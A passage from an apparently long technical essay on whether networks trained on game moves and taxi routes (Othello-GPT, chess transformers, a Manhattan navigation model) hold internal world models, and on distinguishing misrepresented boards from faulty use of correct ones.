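| Nanda and colleagues, removing a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

All the errors in the table are measured against the altered board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* compares the experiment to a story about a crow. From outside a window, the crow hears two people playing Othello and begins to call out legal moves. The players find seeds on the ground, laid out like their board, and rearrange them. When the crow returns, it calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

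To anyone following the real game, the crow has called an illegal move. The network makes the same kind of mistake. Li and colleagues count a prediction as correct if it is legal on the altered board, but the network's input is still the list of moves from the real game, so predictions that are legal only on the altered board are mistakes about the real one. This makes the interventions the clearest evidence that a wrong internal board can cause a wrong move. The input is the same with and without the edit, so it can't explain the change in predictions. Memorised games can't explain the results for unreachable boards, because no legal game leads to them. An edit that merely disrupted the network would also be unlikely to make it predict almost exactly the moves that are legal on the altered board.

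But the researchers introduced that error, so the experiments don't show that Othello-GPT's own illegal moves have the same cause. The network also tended to correct the error, so they had to repeat the edit. An error that arises naturally would have to survive the same corrections, perhaps because the activations for earlier moves contain it too. To test whether such errors cause illegal moves, a researcher would have to correct the network's representation of the disc in a game where it makes an illegal move without any edit.

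Li and colleagues' *latent saliency maps* could help to find the right disc. To make one, they edit the network's representation of each square in turn and record how far the probability of the top prediction falls. In the network trained on random games, the squares that matter are almost exactly those that make the move legal. Many other squares also matter in the championship network, as expected if it has learned some strategy. If F3 stood out in the map for an illegal move like G3, the prediction would seem to depend on what the network represented there. If no square mattered much, the cause would probably lie outside the network's representation of the board.

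An illegal move late in the game, such as at move 50, might come from a simpler process that Nanda and colleagues suspect, which doesn't rely on the whole board. They recorded the first layer at which their probes read all 64 squares correctly and the first at which the network's top-ranked moves were exactly the legal ones. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common as the game went on. In some positions the probes never read the whole board correctly. However, edits to the board representation in late positions still worked, with 0.112 errors on average, so the network still uses the board at that stage.

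### Board errors that never reach the output

Even when the network does use the board, a wrong disc may make no difference. Take a line of four squares, A to D, that ends at D. A is empty, B and C are white, and D is black. It is black's turn, and no other line affects A. A disc on A would trap B and C, so the move is legal. Now suppose the internal board is wrong about one square:

| Error | Internal line | Is A legal on the internal board? |
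|---|---|---|
| C read as black | empty, white, black, black | Yes |
| B read as black | empty, black, white, black | No |
| C read as empty | empty, white, empty, black | No |
| D read as white | empty, white, white, white | No |

If the network represents C as black, the move seems to trap only B, but trapping one disc is enough to make it legal. Likewise, in Li and colleagues' saliency maps, when a move traps several discs in a line, only the first registers as important, because the move stays legal if any of the others changes colour.

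In the other three cases, the network should stop predicting A, even though A is legal. Its top prediction will still be legal if it finds another legal move. An illegal prediction requires the opposite error. If B is black but the network represents it as white, the network will treat A as legal when it isn't, as in the G3 example.

A move may also be legal along several lines at once. A line works only if every square in it is right, but one working line out of eight is enough to make the move legal, so an error in one line doesn't change whether the move is legal if another line works. For both reasons, the rate of illegal moves can greatly understate how often the internal board is wrong.

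An error about one square may change the network's predictions for some moves and not others. If C also lies in a column where its colour decides whether another move is legal, representing it as black will change the prediction for that move. A researcher who wants to check the probe's reading of C has to edit C and look at the prediction for such a move, because the edit would leave the prediction for A unchanged even if the network used the board perfectly.

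### Many local rules

The network could get a disc's colour wrong because of how it computes colours. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) found that the network uses many rules that each apply to a small part of the board. They can't rule out that it also has a single compact procedure, but their best guess is that it doesn't.

One of the rules concerns the fourth row. If the opponent has just played A4, and both B4 and C4 are occupied, a unit in layer 1 shifts the internal board towards "theirs" at B4, C4 and D4. Another unit, in layer 0, blocks the shift if B4 is empty. The network doesn't apply the same rule elsewhere on the board.

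The rule is often right, since a move at A4 may well have trapped the discs next to it. But suppose white plays A4 to trap discs in the column, and the row contains black discs on B4, C4 and D4 with no white disc beyond them. No disc in the row changes colour, but the rule's conditions are met, so the unit pushes the internal board towards showing all three as white. According to Lin and colleagues, the network takes longer to settle the colours of B4 and C4 when the rule misfires, but gets them right in later layers. The internal board is therefore briefly wrong during an ordinary, correct prediction. It would stay wrong if the other rules failed to correct the mistake. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network's rare illegal moves may come from unusual positions that its heuristics handle badly, but they had not tested this.

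The network also seems to use local rules to get from the board to the legal moves. Lin and colleagues count 1,036 arrangements of discs that can make a move legal, and the line from A to D is a typical one. Single units in layers 4 to 6 detect about three quarters of these arrangements almost perfectly. The network also tends to score empty squares next to a disc higher than other illegal squares, perhaps because a legal move is always next to a disc. G3 is next to the disc on F3. If the rules that should exclude G3 are too weak, the network could predict G3 while correctly representing F3 as black, which would be faulty use.

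Researchers can produce errors at this second step as well. For each square, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* picks two arrangements of discs that make a move there legal and switches off the units that respond to one of them. Among the 48 squares away from the centre, the move lost more than 90% of its probability in 34% of the positions where the targeted arrangement made it legal, but in only 8% of those where the other arrangement did. Most of the units that follow such rules are in layers 5 and 6, after the layers that build the board, so switching them off probably damaged how the network uses the board, not its representation of the board. A researcher who saw only the output could not distinguish this from the effect of editing a disc in that representation. In most positions with the targeted arrangement, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability,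 so the network must have other ways of finding it.

Only 913 of the 2,048 units in layer 5 closely follow compact rules. Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, reports mild evidence against the idea that individual units carry out interpretable rules, and proposes that the network copies each disc's colour from its activations for earlier moves. If the network does copy colours this way, a mistake about one disc could persist for several turns.

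### Whether a patchwork is a poor representation or none

Othello-GPT's rules about colours together produce a model of the board. The case study *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* describes the A4 rule as an update to the network's world model, and conjectures that many similar rules add up to the whole board. The result is still a model even though the network computes it from many separate rules, but it will be wrong in places if some of those rules are unreliable.

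A reader commenting on Lin and colleagues' post questions whether a patchwork of rules rules out a general procedure. An electronic circuit that adds numbers in parallel consists of simple local operations, none of which looks like addition. Othello-GPT's rules might likewise amount to one algorithm carried out all at once, if a short description could generate the full list. The objection is fair, but the A4 rule is some evidence against it, because the rule misfires in positions that a general rule for flipping discs would get right. Another comment suggests that rules that are usually right may be close to the best a network can do if it can't update a board move by move.

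Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, treats understanding as a matter of degree. He credits Othello-GPT with some understanding because it predicts moves using an internal model of the board that is accurate though imperfect. He also proposes the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, that networks typically learn locally reliable fragments connected by few general principles. On this view, a patchwork of such fragments still counts as a representation, though a poor one.

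That seems right for most of the game, since separate rules for predicting moves from the move list would not explain why the interventions worked so consistently. The case is weaker near the end of the game, where the network may find some moves without representing the complete board. If a rule goes directly from the move list to a prediction, it uses no representation of the board that could be wrong, so its mistakes are cases of absent representation. The same network could therefore misrepresent the board in one position and make a mistake in another without representing the relevant part of the board.

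It is less clear whether the board is a structural representation in the strict sense. A unit that detects "A empty, B white, C white, D black" responds to a combination of squares, but the fact that these squares lie in a line is built into the unit's connections. The unit could work just as well if the encodings of neighbouring squares had nothing in common, much as a thermostat works regardless of how the shapes of its strip relate to one another. The similarities that Lee and colleagues found between the vectors for neighbouring squares may therefore play no part in the network's predictions.

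Local rules should also affect which errors the network makes. Othello's starting position is unchanged by a 180-degree rotation, so rotating every move in a legal game gives another legal game. A network with one general procedure should make the same mistakes in both games, but if its rules are specific to particular squares, as the A4 rule is, many mistakes should disappear when the game is rotated.

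### Illegal moves that someone else inserts

Cao and colleagues' three kinds of illegal move suggest different faults. A move onto an occupied square would be surprising, because the network identifies occupied squares early. Nanda and colleagues' probe separated empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy partway through the first layer. A move that traps no discs suggests that the network represents a disc's colour wrongly or processes a line of discs incorrectly. The third kind is a move that traps no discs but would have been legal for the opponent. Here the network may represent the wrong player as next to move, in which case it should also favour the opponent's other legal moves.

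Cao and colleagues also tried to detect illegal moves from the network's activations, using moves they had inserted themselves rather than moves Othello-GPT had made. They took legal games, replaced one move between moves 10 and 34 with an illegal one, left the other moves unchanged, and gave the network the result. For comparison, they made versions in which the replacement was legal. Linear probes trained on labelled examples distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy.

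Their second detector needs no labelled examples of illegal moves. Let $z_t$ be the activations in layer 5 after move $t$. The detector measures how far they have travelled since the previous move and compares this with the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ at the same point in legal games:

$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert, \qquad g_t = -\frac{d_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

An unusually short step gives a high $g_t$. A move's score rises with the average of $g$ over the four steps starting with that move, minus the average over the four steps before it. Cao and colleagues report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen illegal move scores higher than a randomly chosen legal one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The detector's AUROC was about 0.68 overall, with 0.76 for moves that trap nothing and 0.60 for moves onto occupied squares.

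They then tried measuring the steps with sparse autoencoders, networks that represent activations as combinations of a few items from a large learned dictionary. The best one raised the AUROC to about 0.75. Neither version is reliable enough to judge single moves. The original detector caught 66% of the illegal moves at the threshold Cao and colleagues chose, but it also flagged 32% of the legal ones.

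The network's activations change in a somewhat distinctive way when someone else puts an illegal move into the game, but they may not when the illegal move is the network's own. Suppose Othello-GPT predicts G3 because it represents F3 as white, and then receives G3 as the next move. G3 is legal on the board it represented, so unless it now represents F3 differently, its activations may look ordinary. If the represented board was correct and the later layers processed the line incorrectly, the move conflicts with that board, and the detector is more likely to flag it. The detector might therefore miss many misrepresentations and catch more cases of faulty use, which would help to tell the two apart. The 115 games in which the network itself played an illegal move could be used to test this.

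### One list of moves and two boards

In ordinary Othello, the list of moves determines which board the network ought to represent. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, removed this certainty by training networks on mixtures of two games. In one variant, NoMidFlip, only the two ends of a trapped line change colour. If black traps three white discs, all three turn black in standard Othello, but the middle one stays white in NoMidFlip. The same moves are often legal in both games for many turns.

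If the network's internal board has a white disc in the middle, it is accurate in one game and wrong in the other, so a researcher can't identify an error from a probe's reading of that disc without knowing which game the network is supposed to be following. The network trained on this mixture encodes the board in largely the same way for both games and has a separate signal, built mainly in layers 4 and 5, for which game it is in. When Chawla and colleagues disabled the components responsible for this signal, the total probability of legal moves fell only from 0.999 to 0.964, but the probability of moves that are legal only in the wrong game rose from 0.0001 to 0.0115.

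In another experiment, the researchers pushed the signal in layer 5 towards NoMidFlip. The network then favoured moves that fit NoMidFlip, but probes still read the NoMidFlip board with hardly any change in accuracy. Such mistakes seem to happen because the network applies one game's rules or board to the other, even though it has the information it needs about both. This is close to Cummins's idea of a misapplied representation.

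A second variant, DelFlank, is much less like Othello. Players can move next to any disc of their own colour, and trapped discs leave the board. DelFlank allows so many sequences of moves that after about 12 moves, a list that is legal in both games almost certainly comes from standard Othello. For such lists, probes in layer 5 read the standard board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only about 67%. If one of these games were DelFlank, the network would accurately represent the standard board, which is the most probable one given the moves, but it would be the wrong board for that game. The network could then predict illegal moves.

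## Chess models that move illegally on a correctly decoded board

Nobody has traced one of Othello-GPT's own illegal moves to faulty use, in which the internal board is right and a later step goes wrong. Balogh and Jelasity studied the same problem in chess. They trained 24 networks, played against them in ways meant to provoke illegal moves, and compared those moves with the board a probe decoded from the network at the time. They concluded that the decoded board usually has little to do with the network's choice of move. Their figures are compatible with more errors in the internal board than that conclusion suggests.

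### Twenty-four networks and five opponents

All 24 networks have the same design, with 12 layers and 86 million parameters, and learn only from lists of moves. The lists give each move as a pair of squares, so "g1f3" moves whatever is on g1 to f3 without naming the piece. The network predicts the starting square and then the destination.

Balogh and Jelasity trained four networks on each of six collections of games. Three collections contain random legal games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million). The others contain 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games in which the chess engine Stockfish played white against engines of varying strength, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. Of the four networks, one learned to predict the next token, and another learned to spread its probability over all the legal options at each step. The other two learned in the same two ways, but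 with a board probe trained alongside the network, which pushes the network to keep a readable board in its activations.

On ordinary games not in their training data, the networks trained on the three largest collections predicted legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. For the networks trained on only 500,000 games, the range was 94.65% to 96.71%. The plain network trained on 10 million random games predicted a legal move 99.86% of the time. Random games average about 97 moves, so even at that rate, roughly one game in eight would contain an illegal prediction.

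Balogh and Jelasity therefore set a stricter standard. Let $s$ be a list of moves, $W(s)$ the set of legal next moves, and $m(s)$ the network's top prediction. The network is *sound* if

$$m(s) \in W(s) \quad \text{for every legal, unfinished game } s$$

A single counterexample shows that a network is not sound, and the opponents' job is to find one. Each game begins with ten moves from the network's training data. The opponent then plays white, always legally, and wins if the network predicts an illegal move or predicts that the game has ended when it hasn't. These are the shares of 1,000 games that each opponent won against three of the plain networks:

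| How the opponent chooses among its legal moves | 500,000 random games | 10 million random games | 16 million Lichess games |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 95.4% | 67.3% | 10.7% |
| The move the network finds most probable | 41.9% | 17.2% | 28.7% |
| The move the network finds least probable | 94.6% | 51.6% | about 7% |
| The move that most disturbs the decoded board | 88.6% | 54.1% | about 6% |
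| The move that makes an illegal reply most probable | 99.6% | 97.2% | about 38.5% |

The opponent in the last row looks one move ahead. For each of its legal moves, it checks the probability of the network's most likely illegal reply, then plays the move for which that probability is highest.

The Lichess network looks fairly reliable, but only in familiar positions. When Balogh and Jelasity began the games with 60 random moves instead, the strongest opponent's success rate rose to 86.4%.

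Some of the failures probably have nothing to do with a board. The networks that learned to spread their probability over all legal moves often collapsed at about move 150, the length of the longest games in training. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the networks have no abstract board independent of the game's length. But networks of another design, which encode the order of moves differently, could still predict legal moves beyond that point, so the collapse may come from how a network numbers its moves.

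### Checking the move against the decoded board

Suppose the network is playing black and predicts a8a4, which moves its rook from a8 to a4. The move is illegal because a black pawn on a7 blocks the rook. If the probe decodes a7 as empty and the rest of the path is also clear, the move is legal on the decoded board, and the incorrect board explains the move. If the probe decodes the pawn correctly, the move is illegal on the decoded board too, so the error must arise later in the network's computation.

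More generally, let $B$ be the real board, $\hat{B}$ the decoded one, and $L(\cdot)$ the set of moves that are legal on a board. An illegal move $a$ is one that is not in $L(B)$. The test is then

$$a \in L(\hat{B}) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{misrepresentation}, \qquad a \notin L(\hat{B}) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{faulty use}$$

Both verdicts assume that the probe reads the network correctly and that the network uses the board it reads.

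Balogh and Jelasity applied the test to games against the opponent that tries to disturb the decoded board. With plain next-token training, the ratio was 0.386 for the network trained on 500,000 random games, 0.279 for 2 million and 0.144 for 10 million. The ratio for the Lichess network was 0.193. Across all 24 networks, the ratios ranged from 0.023 to 0.575.

The paper defines these ratios in two contradictory ways. In the table's caption they are the share of illegal moves that are *legal* on the decoded board, but in the text they are the share that are also *illegal* there. Only the caption's definition fits the conclusion Balogh and Jelasity draw from the low ratios, that the opponent did not win by misleading the probe. That conclusion follows if few of the illegal moves were legal on the decoded board. Under the text's definition, low ratios would mean that most of them were legal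 there, and wrong boards would explain most of the errors.

The results for the networks with a jointly trained probe also support the caption's description of the ratio. On ordinary games, the probe for one of the Lichess networks decodes nearly every square correctly. When the decoded board is correct, an illegal move is also illegal on that board, so the ratio should be close to 0 if the caption is right and close to 1 if the text is right. The reported ratio is 0.023.

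The ratios are harder to interpret because many of the opponent's wins were not illegal moves. Of the 541 games that the plain network with 10 million random games lost to this opponent, it lost 134 by an illegal move and 382 by wrongly predicting the end of the game. The ratio of 0.144 can't be a share of 134 moves, since 19 of them would give 0.142 and 20 would give 0.149. But 78 out of 541 gives exactly 0.144. The ratio for 2 million games also fits the number of losses and not the number of illegal moves. So the false endings seem to be in the denominator, and taking them out changes the result:

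| Random games in training | Games lost | Lost by an illegal move | Reported ratio | Implied number legal on the decoded board | As a share of illegal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 886 | 700 | 0.386 | 342 | 49% |
| 2 million | 779 | 385 | 0.279 | 217 | 56% |
| 10 million | 541 | 134 | 0.144 | 78 | 58% |

On this calculation, about half of the illegal moves were legal on the decoded board, and the share did not fall with more training data. The reported ratio fell because false endings made up more of the losses. (The percentages in the last column are upper limits. A false ending would be correct on a decoded board that showed checkmate, so the 78 could include a few of those.)

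This doesn't mean that misrepresentation caused half of the illegal moves. For the network trained on 500,000 random games, the probe gets about ten of the 64 squares wrong even in ordinary positions, and with that many errors, some illegal moves will be legal on the decoded board by chance. A researcher would need to know how often illegal moves that the network did not predict are legal on the same decoded boards. If a8a4 is legal on those boards no more often than they are, the decoded board doesn't explain why the network predicted it. The result for the network trained on 10 million games is more informative, because its probe gets only about three squares wrong in ordinary positions, though it does worse in games against this opponent.

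The opponent made the probe less accurate but won fewer games than an opponent that moved at random, which is some evidence against misrepresentation. If the network used the decoded board to choose its moves, disturbing that board should have been an effective way to cause illegal moves. But the opponent counts errors on all squares equally, and most of those errors are irrelevant to the network's next move. It may also have favoured positions that cause errors only in the probe.

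### Whether the network uses the decoded board

At least 40% of the illegal moves in the last row of that table were also illegal on the decoded board. In these cases the network appears to have misused the decoded board, but another possible explanation is that it doesn't use that board at all.

Balogh and Jelasity tested this with gradients. Let $x$ be the activations in the last layer, $g_B$ the direction in which a small change to $x$ would most increase the probe's error about the board, and $g_M$ the direction that would most increase the error in predicting the next token. They measured the cosine distance between the two:

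$$1 - \frac{g_B \cdot g_M}{\lVert g_B \rVert \, \lVert g_M \rVert}$$

The distance is 0 if the directions are the same and 1 if they are at right angles. The averages for the 24 networks were between 0.966 and 1.000, which corresponds to angles of 88 to 90 degrees. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the two tasks rely on separate parts of the activations. If so, the decoded board contains information the network doesn't use, and on most theories of structural representation it represents nothing for the network. The illegal moves would then be cases of absent representation, at least with respect to the decoded board.

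The jointly trained probes are the best evidence for this view. For the networks trained on 10 million random games by next-token prediction, adding such a probe during training raised the accuracy of the board decoded from the activations from 95.5% to almost exactly 100%. But the rate of legal moves barely changed, going from 99.86% to 99.85%, and the strongest opponent won 97.6% of games instead of 97.2%. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's imagined network, whose later layers ignore its world model, would behave the same way.

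*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports a similar separation. At every layer, probes perfectly distinguished legal boards from boards that no legal game could reach, yet the networks still proposed moves on the unreachable boards. Nobody had trained them to do otherwise, and the probes may have succeeded partly by counting pieces, so this shows only that a network can encode a distinction without acting on it.

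The gradient test is weaker than it looks. In 768 dimensions, two random directions are usually within a few degrees of a right angle, so angles of 88 to 90 degrees are expected unless the overlap is substantial. Averaging across positions can also hide a connection, because acute angles in some positions cancel obtuse angles in others.

A more serious problem is that the probe and the gradients concern only the last layer. After this layer, the network only turns the activations into probabilities for the next token, so it must already have done most of the computation for choosing a move. It could have used a board representation in the middle layers and no longer need it by the last layer.

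### Edits in the middle layers

An earlier experiment suggests that this happens. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained an 8-layer and a 16-layer network on 16 million Lichess games. The networks processed games one character at a time in standard chess notation, where "Nf3" moves a knight to f3. The smaller network's moves were legal 99.6% of the time, and the larger network's 99.8%. Linear probes that labeled each piece as belonging to the player to move or the opponent classified up to 99.1% of squares correctly in the smaller network and 99.6% in the larger. The same method reached about 75% on untrained networks.

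Karvonen then edited the board, as others had done with Othello-GPT. He took a position in which the network was about to move a certain piece, such as a white pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the activations. He left the list of moves alone and sampled five new moves, in each of 5,000 positions. These are the shares that were legal:

| Network | Legal on the real board | Legal with the piece removed |
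|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8% | 90.4% |
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |

The rise in legal moves from about 40% to about 90% does not by itself show that the edit changed a representation of the board. The unedited network's moves are mostly illegal on the altered board because it keeps trying to move the missing piece, so an edit that only discouraged it from moving that piece would also raise the percentage.

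Moves that are illegal on the real board but legal on the altered one are better evidence. In the 16-layer network, 14.6% of moves after the edit were illegal on the real board and 8.0% were illegal on the altered board, so at least 6.6% were illegal only on the real board. An example is a queen moving from d3 to c2, where the pawn still stands. An edit that only discouraged pawn moves would not make the network treat c2 as empty. These are the errors one would expect from misrepresentation. The same test of legality identifies them, but here the researcher knows which square is wrong because he changed it.

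However, removing one pawn from the network's board representation also made the other pawns less distinct to the probe, which may explain some of the moves that were illegal on both boards.

Karvonen also edited one layer at a time in the 8-layer network. Without any edit, 41.0% of the moves were legal on the altered board. Editing the first layer lowered this share to 7.7%, editing the fifth raised it to a peak of 85.5%, and editing the last left it almost unchanged at 42.5%. Editing the fifth layer alone was nearly as effective as editing several layers. If Balogh and Jelasity's networks work in the same way, a probe on their last layer would read a board that no longer affects the move, even though the network had relied on a board earlier, and the two studies would be compatible.

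The two studies differ in other ways that could matter. Balogh and Jelasity's probes label pieces as white or black, a scheme that made linear probes much less accurate on Othello-GPT. Their networks also learn from a different notation, and they did not edit any activations. Karvonen's result is more direct evidence about whether a chess network uses a board, because he changed the network's internal board and observed the moves, but he did so in positions where the network was playing legally. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) makes the point about language models that neither decoding information nor steering with it identifies the route a model naturally takes from information to action.

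Chess networks of this kind most plausibly use an internal board in their middle layers. It is still unknown whether that board was wrong when Balogh and Jelasity's networks moved illegally. As with Othello-GPT, a researcher could find out by correcting any wrong square in the middle layers and checking whether the illegal move disappears. If the middle-layer board is already correct, and editing it changes the network's other moves as predicted, there is a strong case that the network is misusing a correct board. The jointly trained networks might contain two boards, one in the middle layers that affects the moves and one at the end that only the probe uses.

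### Which illegal moves point to a wrong board

The kind of illegal move also provides some evidence. Balogh and Jelasity sort the errors into seven types, which could have these causes:

| Error | Example | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a piece that isn't there | Starting from an empty square | Probably a wrong board |
| Moving the opponent's piece | Black moves a white knight | Probably a wrong board |
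| Moving a piece that can't move | A rook with no free square | Wrong board or faulty use |
| Moving in an impossible direction | A rook moves diagonally | Wrong board or faulty use |
| Breaking another rule | Jumping over a piece, or castling when it isn't allowed | Wrong board, faulty use or a mistake about earlier moves |
| Producing something that isn't a move | "e8q" | Probably a failure to follow the notation |
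| Ending the game too early | Predicting the end before checkmate | Wrong board, faulty use or a mistake about earlier moves |

Balogh and Jelasity say that only the first two can be clearly attributed to a wrong representation of the board, but even these are not conclusive. Black's knight moves from g8 to f6 early in many games, so a network trained on human play might have a strong tendency to predict g8f6. If this tendency occasionally overrode the network's internal board after the knight had left, the network would move a piece from g8 even though its internal board showed that square as empty.

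A network could move a rook diagonally because it has wrongly recorded the piece as a bishop. This is a real possibility here because the notation doesn't include the piece's name, so the network has to keep track of what stands on each square. But the network could also record the rook correctly and apply the wrong rule.

Castling is ambiguous for a different reason. It moves the king and a rook together, and it is allowed only if neither has moved before. A king that has moved away and come back looks the same on the board as one that has never moved. A network could therefore have all 64 squares right and still castle illegally, because it has no record of the king's earlier move or has a false one. This can also make the test of legality on the decoded board misleading. A researcher who assumes that castling is still available will count the illegal move as legal on the decoded board,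 and will wrongly attribute the error to a mistake in that board.

The ambiguous errors are the common ones. Moving a piece that can't move and breaking one of the miscellaneous rules were always among the most frequent types, and errors involving the rules made up an even larger share against the strongest opponent. Networks trained on random games had the most trouble with king moves. A king may not move onto a square that an enemy piece attacks, so the legality of a king move can depend on a bishop at the far end of the board. If the network makes an illegal king move, it may have misrepresented the bishop's position, or it may have represented the position correctly but failed to compute which squares the bishop attacks.

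Comparing several predictions in the same position could help to separate these cases, and probe error can't affect this check because it needs no probe. In *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, Wolfram and Schein ask whether a model's errors are consistent with a single false picture of the world. The language model gpt-4o made the same mistakes across phrasings and languages, but it was often inconsistent when they asked for the same underlying information in substantially different ways. In the example of the blocked rook, a network that represents a7 as empty should give extra probability to a8a6 and a8a5 as well as a8a4, and less to moving the pawn from a7. If only a8a4 gains probability, a wrong board is a poor explanation.

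### Right information and a wrong answer

Researchers can more easily establish that a network misuses board information when they know it has the correct board. The network in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, receives the current position and the seven before it as input. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes how preferences that this network learned in training can override its look-ahead, so that it computes the right continuation but ranks another move higher. The resulting move is bad but legal, and the error arises after the network has the information it needs.

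Language models can also answer wrongly while their activations carry the right answer. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a linear probe on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model, separated hazardous medical cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 98.2%, but the model's written answers identified only 45.1% of the hazards. These percentages measure different things, so the difference between them is not the share of hazards that the model detected internally but failed to report. As in chess, the probe may have found information that the model doesn't use. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) gives a clearer example of faulty use. A model that had to judge whether items were valid always answered yes, because it scored "yes" above "no" for every item. The margin was usually larger for valid items, though, and counting an answer as yes only above a higher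 threshold, the same for all items, raised accuracy from chance to 81%. The scores therefore contained the information, and the error lay in how the model chose an answer from them.

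## The Manhattan taxi model and the line between a bad map and no map

Researchers who study chess and Othello networks usually look for the board in the activations, but Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, relied mainly on outputs. They trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan and concluded that the networks were very far from recovering its street map, although nearly every turn the networks predicted was legal. If that is right, the networks could have a bad map, several partial maps or no map at all.

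### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues took the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route lists the origin, the destination, moves such as N, NE or W, and a marker for arrival. The moves don't name the intersections along the way, so a network has to infer the taxi's position. The three training sets contained 2.9 million shortest paths, 31 million "noisy" shortest paths (calculated after randomly altering street lengths to imitate traffic), and 91 million random walks.

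The trained networks did well on the usual tests. Their top prediction for the next move was legal almost 100% of the time, and a linear probe recovered the taxi's current intersection in 91% to 99% of cases. For new pairs of origin and destination, 97% of the shortest-path network's routes were the shortest possible.

However, legal next moves are weak evidence of a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board. Its errors appear only over a long series of moves, when it picks a column that is already full.

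They therefore compare whole continuations. Let $C(s)$ be the set of continuations that the real map allows after a partial route $s$, and $\hat{C}(s)$ the set that the network accepts, meaning that it gives every step a probability above 1%. If two routes $s_1$ and $s_2$ lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are possible after both. A network that has recovered the map should therefore satisfy

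$$\hat{C}(s_1) = \hat{C}(s_2)$$

*Compression* measures how often the network allows the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same state. *Distinction* concerns routes that lead to different states, where some continuations are possible after one route but not the other. Its recall is the share of these real differences that the network reproduces, and its precision is the share of the network's differences that are real.

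| Training routes | Intersection recovered by probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network almost always distinguishes different states, but half the time it treats two routes to the same state differently. This difference appears only in longer continuations. When Vafa and colleagues checked a single move, the network's compression score was 1.00. This may be because the network has several partial maps and uses one or another depending on how the taxi arrived.

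### The reconstructed map and the detours

To see what map the outputs implied, Vafa and colleagues had each network generate routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections and wrote an algorithm that draws a map to fit the routes. The algorithm keeps the real intersections and uses real streets wherever it can. When a network makes an illegal move, the algorithm adds a false street and picks the endpoint that lets it follow the most subsequent moves. The map for the random-walk network contains streets that would need flyovers to cross other streets, and streets with impossible orientations, such as one labelled NW that faces east.

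A network with a perfect map might still output a wrong move now and then. As a control, Vafa and colleagues took valid routes and altered a random move in a fifth of them, to match the random-walk network's rate of invalid routes. The map they reconstructed from these altered routes looked much more like Manhattan than the one reconstructed from the network's routes.

This control makes isolated slips an unlikely explanation, but the network could also have the right map and lose track of the taxi's position. Suppose the taxi is at corner A, but the network represents it at corner B, six blocks away. The network will then output moves that are legal from B. To fit them, the algorithm may have to add a street from A to somewhere near B, passing over the streets in between. In the control, the moves after the altered one are still legal from the taxi's true position, so the algorithm usually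 needs to add only one short false street.

Vafa and colleagues also tested how the networks coped with detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's move with another legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. Random detours used any legal move, and adversarial detours used the one the network ranked lowest. The table gives the share of routes that were valid:

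| Training routes | Type of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Random | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | Random | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | Random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |
| Shortest paths | Adversarial | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | Adversarial | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | Adversarial | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

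A driver with a street map can recover from a wrong turn, but one who has only memorised routes may not. The results are therefore evidence against the shortest-path networks having a usable map. This evidence is not conclusive, because a detour also produces a kind of route that was not in the networks' training data.

### The same tests on Othello

The two Othello networks that Li and colleagues trained also scored very differently on these tests. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for recall, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, only 5% of the championship network's games remained legal throughout, compared with 97% of the random-game network's.

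A compression score of zero doesn't show that the championship network lacks a representation of the board. Two openings that lead to the same position may be typical of different players, and a network can predict expert moves better by using that difference. It could represent the board identically after both openings and still accept different continuations. The test positions also came from random games, which are unlike its training games. The detour results are harder to explain, because a network that used an accurate representation of the board shouldn't make illegal moves, whatever it had learned about players' habits. But the championship network's representation might be accurate only in familiar positions.

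### Five towns in a row

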